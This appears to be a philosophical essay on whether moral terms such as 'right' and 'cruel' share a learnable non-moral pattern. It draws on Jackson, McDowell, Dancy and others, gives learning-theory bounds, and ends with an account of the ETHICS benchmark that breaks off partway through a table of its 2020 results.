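# What language models' handling of moral concepts shows about whether morality has a learnable descriptive structure

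## Whether moral terms follow a descriptive pattern

People mostly accept that an act is right, wrong, cruel or fair because of other things about it, such as that it caused pain or broke a promise. Philosophers disagree about how orderly that connection is. Moral generalists hold that moral thought depends on principles, and many of them expect right acts to share something that can be stated without moral words. Moral particularists deny that moral thought depends on principles, and some of them hold that right acts have nothing in common beyond being right, so any account of rightness in non-moral terms would be a list of unrelated cases.

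Large language models provide experimental evidence on this old dispute. A model learns from a finite body of text and can then give verdicts on acts the text never described, judging them right, wrong, acceptable or the like. Its verdicts often match people's. This is at least a difficulty for the view that there is nothing to learn except individual cases. How serious the difficulty is depends on what exactly the view denies, because philosophers have used the same name for several different denials.

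A *descriptive property* is one we can pick out in non-moral words, such as causing pain or breaking a promise. A *descriptive pattern* is a shared feature that we can state without moral words and use to go from known cases to new ones. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that descriptive properties determine moral ones, but they disagree about whether moral terms follow a descriptive pattern.

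### Supervenience and Jackson's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences. Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the descriptive, meaning that there can be no moral difference without a descriptive difference. This is only a claim about covariation, so it leaves open which descriptive facts matter and why. Even someone who believed that everybody ought always to do what he himself wants could accept it.

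Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, suggest counting as descriptive whatever language remains after one removes the moral vocabulary. Descriptive facts then include facts about how people and other sentient creatures respond to things, and how they would respond in circumstances that never arise. On this definition, a regularity in what people disapprove of is descriptive even if the acts have nothing else in common. Much of the evidence from language models depends on that possibility.

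Frank Jackson built an argument on supervenience in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). Suikkanen reconstructs it for rightness in *Non-Naturalism*, roughly as follows.

1. Take every possible right act, including those in worlds that differ from ours.
2. For each one, write a complete description in non-moral words, covering the act's relations to everything around it. Call the descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
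3. Join the descriptions with "or". Every right act satisfies the resulting predicate, because its own description is on the list.
4. No other act satisfies it. An act that did would match some right act in every descriptive respect while differing from it morally, and supervenience rules that out.
5. So "is right" and the long predicate are coextensive, meaning that they apply to exactly the same possible acts: for every possible act x, Right(x) ↔ D₁(x) ∨ D₂(x) ∨ D₃(x) ∨ …
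6. Predicates that apply to the same things in all possible cases ascribe the same property. Rightness therefore *is* the descriptive property of being D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

One technical worry is how to reach step 5. Jackson's own premise is that two whole worlds exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike morally. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that coextension follows only from stronger claims, which are more open to doubt. For this reason, Suikkanen's version compares individual acts. McNaughton and Rawling report in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons* that Jackson later added a principle that any act descriptively the same as a right act in its own world is also right. Few people in the debate want to reject the argument at this step.

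Step 6 draws more criticism. Necessarily, every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa. Jackson thinks that "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" express one property, conceived in two ways. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, replies that sides and angles are plainly different things. Suikkanen calls the exchange a stalemate of intuitions. McNaughton and Rawling's objection seems better to me, though it concerns reasons for action rather than rightness. Suppose people have a reason to do something exactly when doing it would increase happiness. Then Anne has a reason to read to Betty *because* the reading would please them both, and if one property holds because of another, there are two properties. Jackson and Pettit themselves say that supervenience makes a very strong case for identity but does not prove it.

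Experiments on language models cannot show whether the long disjunction of descriptions is rightness itself or merely accompanies it everywhere, because a model that sorted every act correctly would do so in either case. Experiments might provide evidence about which descriptions belong in the disjunction.

### What is wrong with a very long disjunction

Step 5 works whatever the right acts are like, since it requires only that each act have a description and that the descriptions be joined with "or". Jackson grants that moral properties are "possibly infinite disjunctive descriptive properties", and that people may need moral language in practice to capture the similarities among the descriptions. McNaughton and Rawling conclude that his identity claim is consistent with there being no pattern at all.

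A *disjunctive property* is one given by a list joined by "or", whose items may have nothing else in common, such as being a teapot or a prime number or a Tuesday. Supervenience guarantees only an extreme case, a disjunction in which every item is the complete description of a possible world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. These items do not repeat from one case to another, and no agent could use them. A person who had memorised the first billion would know nothing about the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such a connection is not a moral principle, since it includes irrelevant facts and explains nothing.

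Still, any property can be written as a disjunction, as Yablo observes in *Red, Bitter, Best*, so this alone doesn't count against a property. Electric charge, for example, is positive charge or negative charge, and nobody considers that a defect. Yablo borrows a better test from the philosopher David Lewis, on which a property is disjunctive to the extent that it is much less natural than the properties it joins. A natural property is, roughly, one that marks a real similarity among its instances.

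Majors argues that moral goodness fails a test of this general kind. Electrons form a physical kind because they share a mass and a charge, which can be stated in the vocabulary of physics. Majors holds that the members of any descriptive kind must likewise have something in common that is visible at the descriptive level. The entries on the list for "morally good" each suffice for goodness, but that is a moral commonality. Majors compares them with the possible physical bases of a mental state such as a belief, which share something psychological but nothing physical, as physicists classify things. He adds that nobody could draw up the list without first knowing which things are good.

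Majors's objection is sound if moral terms follow no descriptive pattern, but that last point does not establish that they follow none. Chemists also needed an ordinary speaker's grasp of "water" to know which samples to collect, and the samples turned out to share a molecular structure. Similarly, needing moral knowledge to gather the cases leaves open whether those cases have a descriptive feature in common.

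A disjunction without unity is also a poor candidate for what the word "right" refers to. People misapply the word and argue about it, yet they seem to be talking about the same thing. One popular explanation is that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they mark deep similarities, so a word can refer to such a property even when speakers' use of the word does not track it perfectly. A patternless list has no such advantage, and replacing one obscure entry with another would produce a list that fits people's usage about as well. Yablo reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that supervenience shows at most that any decent candidate for the meaning of an evaluative word is descriptive. There could still be many candidates, none of which deserves to count as *the* property.

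### Shapelessness

In a much-quoted passage of 1981, John McDowell suggested that an outsider might be unable to learn how a community applies a moral term. The outsider he had in mind does not share the community's evaluative outlook and knows its members' acts only under non-moral descriptions. However many examples the outsider is given of acts to which the term applies, there may be no way, in non-moral terms, "of grouping just such items together", and hence no way to extend the classification to new cases. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) explains why this is compatible with supervenience. Supervenience requires a descriptive difference wherever two verdicts differ, but the acts that fall under one verdict need not form a kind that anyone could recognise without moral concepts.

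*Shapelessness* is Simon Blackburn's label for the thesis that the things a moral term applies to are not unified by any descriptive similarity. This is a stronger claim than that we lack a non-moral word for exactly those things. McDowell allowed that someone might coin such a word, but thought people might be able to learn it only by relying on their grasp of the moral term.

Defenders of the view that moral terms follow no descriptive pattern argue mostly from examples. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as ways of being cruel. She finds no way to say what they share, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin describes a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it may be kind if the child's teeth are at risk. Sharing may still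 be kinder if somebody has just hurt the child's feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations can go on indefinitely.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues more generally from *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but sometimes a reason to keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents Dancy as holding that principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* treats shapelessness as the essential commitment of particularism. But holism alone does not imply shapelessness. If funniness counts in favour of a remark except at funerals and in a few similar settings, the influence of context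 itself follows a rule that a learner could pick up.

Particularism has weaker and stronger forms, and the difference matters to anyone designing a test. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that no finite set of descriptive conditions fixes the correct verdict. The stronger is that no descriptive condition *always counts in favour* of a verdict. A person can accept the first and reject the second. Causing pain might then always count against an act without always making it wrong, and a learner could get many verdicts right by giving each such feature a suitable weight. If the stronger claim is true, there are no such features to weight.

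Roberts develops the thesis for *thick* concepts, such as tactful or courageous, which describe and evaluate at once. (Right and good are *thin*.) Some philosophers hold that nobody can split "tactful" into a non-moral description plus bare approval, and Roberts argues that their view differs from its rivals only if they accept shapelessness. Tact may mean slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. It may even mean rudely interrupting someone who is about to make a blunder. Roberts allows that tactful acts may share a rough description, along the lines of "something to do with concern for other people's feelings", but the thesis rules out a description that fits all tactful acts and no others.

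The same article describes a rival account, on which a set of non-moral features does lie behind "tactful" but is very hard to detect and forms no part of the word's meaning. An outsider would then almost certainly fail, as McDowell predicted, even though shapelessness would be false. Roberts says that neither side has a conclusive argument.

### Whether moral terms are special

Väyrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in Context*, makes the most useful criticism here by distinguishing two theses that often appear together. The weaker thesis is that the *meaning* of a moral term has no non-moral rule built into it. The stronger is that no non-moral similarity unifies the things the term correctly applies to, even if we look beyond meaning to which acts really are cruel or right. Philosophers who draw large conclusions about the nature of ethics from shapelessness need the stronger thesis. Väyrynen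 argues that most of those conclusions would not follow even from that thesis, and finds no direct argument for it in the literature, so whether it is true remains an open question.

The literature does contain the observation behind the examples about cruelty and kindness: no non-moral description seems to capture everything a moral term applies to. Väyrynen accepts this observation but denies that it has anything to do with morality. Other terms also seem to cover more than can be described without them. It is hard to say what painful things have in common without using "painful" or a similar word, and "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define too. Biologists classify parts of an organism by their role in development, and a part can keep its role while the genes and molecules beneath it change. McNaughton and Rawling give the everyday example of tin-openers, which are all physical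 objects, though a physicist with no notion of purpose would see no sense in grouping them together.

Roberts anticipates part of this objection in a footnote. "Animal" may be shapeless at the level of the features that make something an animal, but animals still share a non-evaluative property, being an animal. On the view Roberts sets out, cruel acts share only an evaluative property. The reply is fair, but it depends on having already decided which properties are evaluative. The experience that was supposed to be the evidence, trying to define a term and failing, is the same for "animal" and "cruel".

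Experiments on whether models can learn moral terms need matched non-moral controls. Suppose a language model learns to sort acts into wrong and not wrong, and gets nine in ten right. That result alone doesn't show whether the model's success reflects something about morality or about how such models learn any word that lacks a neat definition. To separate the two, an experimenter can run the same procedure with terms like "painful", "dangerous" or "illegal", using the same number of examples, of similar length and with similar levels of agreement among people. If "wrong" is no harder to learn than "painful", then moral terms show no special shapelessness, at least none that affects the model's learning. If "wrong" takes far more examples, or the model starts to fail sooner on new kinds of case, defenders of shapelessness would have a measured difference between moral terms and the rest,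 which they have so far lacked.

### Existence, unity and learnability

Three claims run together easily in this debate, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Given a strong enough form of supervenience, Jackson's first five steps show that there *exists* a descriptive property which all and only right acts have. This claim needs no experiment, and a particularist can readily accept it. Defenders of shapelessness deny that the property is *unified*, meaning that its instances resemble one another in some way that can be stated without moral words. It is a further claim that a finite learner can *acquire* the property from a limited number of examples, and that claim is about learners and their data as much as about morality.

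Even if a moral term follows a single descriptive pattern, that pattern may not be learnable. Suppose that an act is right exactly when it produces more happiness over the whole future than any alternative. This rule fits in one line, but a learner given two-sentence stories with verdicts may never recover it, because the stories leave out nearly everything the rule depends on. A learner's failure is therefore weak evidence for shapelessness. Väyrynen makes the related point that shapelessness is a thesis about what is possible in principle, and that it does not follow from the existence of patterns too complex for people to put into words or thoughts.

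Successful learning does not show that the cases share a single pattern. A schoolchild can memorize the capitals of Europe without any pattern linking them. A learner can also handle most common cases by comparing each new one to the most similar case it has seen, using one kind of similarity for lies and another for theft. Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that because moral words can be learned, there is a pattern behind them. The strength of that argument depends on how well a learner can judge new cases through such local comparisons alone.

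### How language models learn, and some terms for testing them

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the longest stage of training, developers have it predict each next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The result is a *base model*. Nobody has to define "cruel" for the model, because its weights come to reflect the contexts in which the word appears. Since the text is full of people's moral opinions, a language model is an imperfect stand-in for McDowell's outsider.

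*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a base model into an *instruction-tuned model*, which acts as an assistant, and their examples usually include some that show what to refuse or advise against. A moral regularity in an assistant's answers may therefore come from company policy. Researchers also fine-tune models for experiments, such as on several thousand short stories, each with a verdict.

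A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can record these and check whether texts about wrong acts produce systematically different activations from texts about harmless ones. This lets them look for a moral distinction inside the model without relying on what it writes.

Most of the verdicts in such studies are *crowd labels*, which researchers collect from paid or volunteer annotators and use as training or test data. A model that scores 90 per cent against these labels agrees with the annotators on nine cases in ten, but the annotators may be wrong. Väyrynen notes the same problem in the philosophers' thought experiment, where the outsider tries to follow what insiders *call* cruel, and insiders can be mistaken about what is cruel.

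Researchers usually test a model on *in-distribution* cases, which they set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. An *out-of-distribution case* differs systematically from the training cases, for example in topic, format or source. The distinction matters because a model can rely on *surface cues*, features of wording or format that correlate with the label but don't make the act right or wrong. If a collection happens to describe wrong acts in longer sentences, a model can score well by tracking sentence length. A random test set from that collection will not reveal this, but a test set from another source may.

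Many of the experiments take their categories from *Moral Foundations Theory*, a psychological theory by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory describes what people care about when they moralise, so a model that reproduces its categories has matched a description of human moral psychology, which may or may not correspond to what makes acts right.

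## What success in learning moral verdicts would prove

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith set out their argument from learnability in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children hear "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts, then apply it to acts that nobody has mentioned to them. Whether a language model's similar success supports the same conclusion depends on how much the cases must have in common before anyone can learn from them.

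### The argument from learnability

Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from the way new facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide that it was right after all. When we find out that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first view. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, reconstructs the argument that follows. In a slightly shortened form it runs:

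1. Worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike morally.
2. So there are necessary truths that lead from descriptions to verdicts: if an act is D₁ it is right, if it is D₂ it is right, and so on.
3. Either these truths follow a pattern or they are a random collection.
4. People are finite, yet they learn moral terms from a limited number of cases and apply them properly to new ones.
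5. They could not do this if the collection were random.
6. So there is a pattern, and right acts have something descriptive in common.

Steps 1 and 2 restate the supervenience claim behind Jackson's identity argument. Jackson, Pettit and Smith grant that supervenience alone allows a random connection between the descriptive and the moral, so the argument depends on the claims about learners in steps 4 and 5.

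Step 4 is less secure than it looks. Some experimental philosophers suspect that people have no clear moral concepts, only a mixed set of dispositions to judge. Tsu (2012) mentions this doubt in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* but sets it aside because both camps assume that people are competent. The doubt is harder to set aside for language models, because a model that matches people's verdicts has also learned any incoherence in them.

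Sukristiono lists three objections that Jackson, Pettit and Smith try to answer. In one, a particularist might say that the pattern exists only at the moral level and has no descriptive counterpart. They reply that particularism would then no longer be an interesting view. Another objection looks for the pattern in thick terms such as "generous" or "just". But generosity also supervenes on descriptive facts, and people learn "generous" from a limited number of cases, so the same argument applies to thick terms.

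Finally, the pattern might be real but impossible to put into words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if nobody could know the pattern, nobody could know what is right, and that people can at least partly express whatever they do know of it. The second claim is weak, because people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state any rule of grammar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists themselves make this comparison.

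Tsu reports that Jay Garfield raises the opposite worry. If the pattern is short enough for people to learn, somebody should have been able to write it down by now. If it is enormously complex, Jackson and his co-authors need to explain how anyone learns it. Language models weaken this objection somewhat. Models trained by prediction learn many complicated regularities of grammar and idiom that nobody has written down, so a learner can acquire a pattern without being able to state it. This doesn't show that morality has such a pattern.

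### What the cases need to share

Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have nothing in common except being games. Tennis resembles one game in one way and a second game in another, and games as a whole are linked by overlapping similarities. In Tsu's model of this, games G₁ and G₂ share a feature F₁, G₂ and G₃ share F₂, and G₃ and G₄ share F₃, but no feature belongs to all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the games still have a *disjunctive commonality*, because each has F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

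That is better than the list "G₁ or G₂ or G₃ or G₄", since a list like that can be written for any four things. Knowing the list of features, unlike knowing only the list of games, lets a person recognise a fifth game that has F₂. Tsu accepts the distinction but thinks that many disjunctions of kinds are trivial too. People apply the word "jade" consistently, although it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu thinks nobody wanted to deny that all jade is similar in being one or the other, or that stealing and killing are similar in being cases of "stealing or killing".

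The disjunction is far from trivial for a learner. A trainee jeweller who has handled enough of both minerals can sort new stones. But this success gives no evidence about whether jade is one mineral or two, which is the problem with arguing from learnability to unity. Step 5 is plausible if "pattern" means anything that lets a learner go beyond the cases already seen, but false if it means a single similarity shared by all the cases.

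### How many examples a rule needs

A simplified case makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that twenty yes/no features describe an act completely, all of them in non-moral words: whether somebody feels pain, whether the agent broke a promise, whether the person affected agreed, and so on. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible acts. A learner sees some of them at random, each with its correct verdict, and chooses a rule that fits them all from a set H of candidate rules. The standard bound on the number of examples m is

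m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the share of errors we will tolerate on further acts from the same source, and δ is the chance we accept of ending up with a worse rule than that.

In this derivation, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of acts. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad rule in H fits all m examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

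With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner that finds a rule that fits its examples will be at least 90 per cent accurate, with 95 per cent confidence, after the following numbers of examples.

| Candidate rules | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One conjunction of features | 3²⁰ | about 250 |
| An "or" of ten conjunctions | at most 3²⁰⁰ | about 2,230 |
| An "or" of a hundred conjunctions | at most 3²⁰⁰⁰ | about 22,000 |
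| Any labelling whatever | 2^1,048,576 | about 7.3 million |

A conjunction is a rule such as "it causes pain, and the person did not agree". For each of the 20 features, it can require the feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, which gives 3²⁰ possible rules. Joining ten such rules with "or" makes a small disjunctive property, and the ten rules may be as unrelated as jadeite and nephrite. Learning it takes about nine times as many examples as learning a single conjunction, but that is still only a fifth of one per cent of all possible acts.

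The last row differs from the others because it requires seven times more examples than there are acts. Suppose that every way of labelling the million acts is equally likely. However many verdicts the learner has seen, exactly half of the labellings that fit them label the next unseen act as wrong, so accuracy on unseen acts stays at 50 per cent. A learner could reach 90 per cent over the whole collection only by memorising the verdicts on about 840,000 acts and guessing the rest.

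Success on unseen cases rules out a total lack of pattern in moral verdicts. A learner that guessed would get 90 out of 100 such verdicts right less than once in ten quadrillion attempts. To that extent Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, and the verdicts cannot be a bare list. They could still easily form a finite disjunction, though, and many particularists would accept one if its items had nothing else in common.

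Even this result covers only the bulk of cases. In a collection where half the acts are wrong, ten common kinds of wrongdoing might account for four fifths of the wrong acts, while the remaining fifth are wrong in endlessly varied ways that follow no rule. A learner that recognizes the ten kinds and calls everything else acceptable will score 90 per cent. It would score the same if the remaining cases did follow a rule that it had missed.

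The bound also assumes that the labels contain no errors, but crowd labels do, and errors greatly increase the number of examples required. The corresponding standard bound for noisy labels is about 45,000 examples to come within ten percentage points of the best "or" of ten conjunctions.

A particularist's more basic complaint is that a fixed list of features begs the question. With twenty features, every possible labelling is some finite disjunction, so the particularist's claim that no finite set of conditions settles the verdicts is false from the start. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, argues that any natural feature can become morally important in the right context. Yellow shoelaces matter if you promised your girlfriend to wear them, and today being Tuesday matters if that is the day of the funeral of a friend who died to save your life.

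One answer is that the promise matters and the colour doesn't, so the single feature "keeps a promise" covers the shoelace case. Tsu finds this unconvincing as an account of what a conscientious person notices, but it seems adequate for a learner, who needs only a feature general enough to cover the case. The dispute is over whether some finite set of general features covers every case, and an experimenter who picks the features in advance cannot settle it.

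### Prototypes and exceptions

According to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people learn many concepts by picking up features of typical members, which atypical members may lack. In her experiments, people took less time to identify robins as birds than to identify penguins as birds. Tsu argues from this that people can be competent with a concept even if its members have no feature in common, and adds in the 2020 article that the rule-based model of Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot account for typicality.

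Rosch's findings count against a single shared feature, but they are less of a problem for a descriptive rule. Suppose an act is wrong if it has at least seven of ten particular features. No feature is then common to all wrong acts, and an act with all ten is a more typical wrong act than one with seven. Written out with "or", this rule takes 120 separate conjunctions, one for each way of choosing seven features from ten, but it is short in a vocabulary that allows counting. If the candidate rules are all those that count features in this way, about 280 of our twenty-feature acts are enough examples to learn it.

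Little makes a related point with an example from Hilary Putnam, which Sukristiono retells. A square peg goes through a square hole but not through a round one. Someone could describe the arrangement of atoms in each square peg and still miss the shape the pegs share. Little thinks that explaining why an act is cruel by listing physical details fails in the same way. But squareness is a non-moral property. The example shows that describing things too finely can hide a pattern, but it gives no reason to think that the only pattern left is a moral one. Tsu makes a stronger objection, that Jackson, Pettit and Smith never say which measure of similarity they are using. Without one, the claim that similar acts deserve similar verdicts is empty, and so is any count of the items in a disjunction.

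Another way to learn without a common feature is through *defaults*, generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. We infer that Tweety flies when we are told that Tweety is a bird, and withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. "Breaking a promise is wrong" may work like this. Tsu points out that a feature some members of a category lack is not common to them all, so Jackson and his co-authors cannot count a default as a shared pattern. This is fair, but a learner can pick up regular exceptions along with the default, as it can under Dancy's holism.

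Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a similar argument for generalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a practically wise person can judge reliably across a full range of novel circumstances, and that this is possible only if finitely many considerations count as reasons and finitely many others defeat or enable them. Critics reply that this exaggerates what wise people can do, since moral skill may work in a wide range of situations and still fail in utterly novel ones.

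Experiments can address this disagreement. If a learner is trained on examples of only nine of the ten unrelated conjunctions in the earlier rule, it has no basis for classifying acts of the tenth kind as wrong and will mostly classify them as harmless. If the ten kinds instead share a feature that the learner has found, it should recognise the tenth as well. Testing for this difference requires holding out a whole kind of wrong act, because a random test set cannot reveal it.

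Jonathan Dancy accepts that people learn moral concepts from instances. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he denies that this requires the instances to be similar in a way that only a generalist could accept. He also suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn without such a similarity, and Marcello Guarini tested this idea with small networks in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*.

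### The reaction as the shared element

On a view Tsu draws from John McDowell, the cases need not have anything in common, because people's responses are what unite them. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why they are pious. The foreigner lacks a "form of life", a shared sense of what is outrageous, funny or fitting.

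This bears directly on step 5. A person with a sense of humour can sort new jokes into funny and unfunny by noticing which ones amuse them, without any rule about jokes. In the same way, a child with roughly the same feelings as the surrounding adults needs only to learn that "cruel" goes with a certain kind of horror, and can then sort acts by whether they provoke that feeling. The child could therefore learn to group acts that look like a random collection to an outsider.

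Jackson, Pettit and Smith can agree that outsiders need to absorb a culture and still maintain that the acts have something in common. McDowell can allow a common element too. Tsu notes that McDowell claims only that there *need not* be one, whereas the argument from learnability requires that there *must* be. Tsu is right, and the argument fails as a proof.

The reply has a drawback, however. Human reactions have causes, and whatever makes people recoil from some acts and not others responds to descriptive facts about those acts. So there is at least a regularity in which acts people with a given upbringing recoil from. Väyrynen observes that a reaction-based account of moral concepts would lead to shapelessness if we could not describe the relevant reactions, and the conditions for having them, in non-evaluative terms. If we can identify the reaction only as "judging the act to be wrong",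 then nothing descriptive unites the acts. If anger, avoidance and a wish to punish are enough to identify it, the acts do have a descriptive property in common, though that property is at least as much about us as about the acts.

A language model starts training without any human upbringing. If it learns to apply "cruel" to new acts as people do, then written descriptions contain enough information for the task, and a learner does not need to start out with the feelings. Children's learning could not show this. The result would be strong evidence against McDowell's suggestion about the outsider if it were not for the text the model was trained on.

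### Moral words in the training text

Unlike McDowell's outsider, a base model is trained on novels, court reports, sermons, advice columns and arguments between strangers, in which people frequently call things cruel or unfair. These texts describe acts together with verdicts on them, often with reasons. Even where the moral words are missing, the text records who apologised, who was ashamed and who went to prison.

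A model that predicts moral verdicts may have learned how people use moral words without learning what the acts they describe with those words have in common. Someone could similarly learn to predict a wine critic's scores by studying old reviews, including the critic's bias toward certain vineyards, without learning what makes a wine good. The model will also reproduce people's mistakes where these are regular, and the better it predicts their verdicts, the more of these mistakes it will reproduce.

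Fine-tuning on a small number of labelled cases doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model, after reading all this text, already represents a thousand different distinctions between acts, one of which is "the sort of thing people call wrong". The examples then only have to indicate which distinction the experimenter means. With |H| = 1,000 and the same ε and δ as before, the bound falls to about 100 examples, fewer than a single conjunction of features requires. Quick learning would then be evidence about the text the model has read, but only weak evidence about how simple the boundary between right and wrong is.

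An experimenter could remove every moral word from the training text, train a new model and only then supply verdicts. That model would be closer to the outsider, but its training text would still contain the anger and the apologies, and removing those too would remove much of what happens when people wrong each other. Comparisons with non-moral terms are more practical, but they need care because people also write constantly about what is painful, dangerous or illegal.

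### Four readings of a model's success

Suppose a model's moral verdicts on new acts match people's nine times in ten. There are at least four possible explanations, and experiments provide much more evidence about some than about others.

The model may have learned a *descriptive pattern* in the acts themselves, for example that wrong acts impose a harm on someone who has not agreed to it. It may have learned a *pattern in human reactions* and be predicting what people would condemn, whether or not the condemned acts resemble one another. It may have learned a *patchwork of local similarities*, so that how it sorts lies is unrelated to how it sorts thefts. Or it may depend on *surface cues*, such as more violent verbs in the stories about wrong acts.

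| Reading | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Descriptive pattern | The model judges familiar kinds of wrong well and fails on a kind missing from its training, but passes the same test for a matched non-moral term |
| Pattern in human reactions | The model keeps to one verdict where people change theirs with the framing or from one community to another, although the act is the same |
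| Patchwork of local similarities | The model learns from verdicts in one area of life and succeeds in another that contains no similar cases |
| Surface cues | The verdict survives thorough rewording, and changes when a small change in the facts ought to change it |

The result against surface cues is the easiest of these to obtain, because an experimenter can rewrite a story and check whether the model's verdict changes. Evidence against a patchwork is harder to get. An experimenter can keep thefts, for example, out of the labelled examples, but not out of the model's earlier training text, which contains thousands of them along with what people thought of them. Success on the omitted kind of case could come from that earlier training, so failure is more informative.

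The readings can also all be true of the same model. It might follow a fairly simple pattern for physical harm, rely on local comparisons for questions of loyalty, and be misled by wording in both. An overall accuracy score would average these effects together, so separate results for each kind of case are more informative.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a pattern in the acts and a pattern in people's reactions, because people mostly react to features of the acts. Cases where reactions vary while the facts stay fixed can help separate the two. For example, people often judge a policy more favorably when told how many lives it saves than when told how many people it lets die, though the outcomes are the same. A model that only predicts reactions should show the same shift, while one that tracks outcomes should not. However, an instruction-tuned model's steady verdict could come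 from its developers' policy on consistency, so the base model is the better one to test.

Looking inside the model is of limited help here. If theft, cruelty and betrayal all produced a common change in its activations, that would be evidence against a patchwork. But we would also expect a common change in a model that had learned only that people condemn these things.

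## Benchmarks that compare models' moral verdicts with people's

Most evidence that language models match people's moral verdicts comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test cases and answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that researchers mainly test whether models agree with people about carefully selected scenarios. What we can infer from a high score about a descriptive pattern depends on how the scenarios were selected and where the answers came from.

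### The five parts of ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples in English. Paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site wrote most of them. The rest are longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Researchers have since used ETHICS to test Delphi, a system that learned from crowd verdicts, and to train probes of models' activations. ETHICS has five parts, and the label means something different in each.

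| Part | What the model has to predict | Agreement needed to keep an example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way | 4 of 5 annotators, or 95% of votes for the Reddit stories |
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 4 of 5 annotators |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of someone's role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 annotators |
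| Virtue ethics | Whether a trait such as "rude" fits the person in the story | 3 of 3 annotators |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Majority of 7 annotators |

Only the commonsense part of ETHICS consists of verdicts on acts. The utilitarianism part contains no moral judgments, because the workers ranked situations by how pleasant a typical American would find them. One pair compares getting a cancer diagnosis on your birthday with getting one on your wedding day. The utilitarianism part can therefore serve as a rough version of the non-moral control that a test of shapelessness needs, although its format and agreement rule differ from those of the commonsense part.

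The deontology part bears most directly on particularism, since many of its examples pair a duty with a possible exception. In one, someone asks, "Could you walk my dog now?" Saying that the dog had a walk half an hour ago is a good excuse, but saying that the neighbours don't walk theirs is a bad one. A model that sorts such excuses correctly has learned something about when an ordinary reason stops counting.

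### The launch scores

Hendrycks and colleagues took two precautions against surface cues. In most parts, workers wrote similar examples with opposite labels, such as one in which a customer knowingly leaves with too much change and one in which she returns it. The researchers also built a Hard Test set from the examples on which two small language models made the largest errors. To find these, they trained the models on four fifths of the examples, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with five different splits. They used a sample of the other examples as the ordinary test set, after a further check that annotators agreed.

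The 2020 results are now mainly of historical interest. All the language models here were fine-tuned on ETHICS except GPT-3, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. The "word averaging" baseline ignores word order.

| Model | Commonsense, ordinary / hard (%) | Average of five parts, ordinary / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 / 44.0 | 33.5 / 22.2 |
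| GPT-3 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 39.3 / 32.3 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 / 48.7 | 51.6 / 24.0 |
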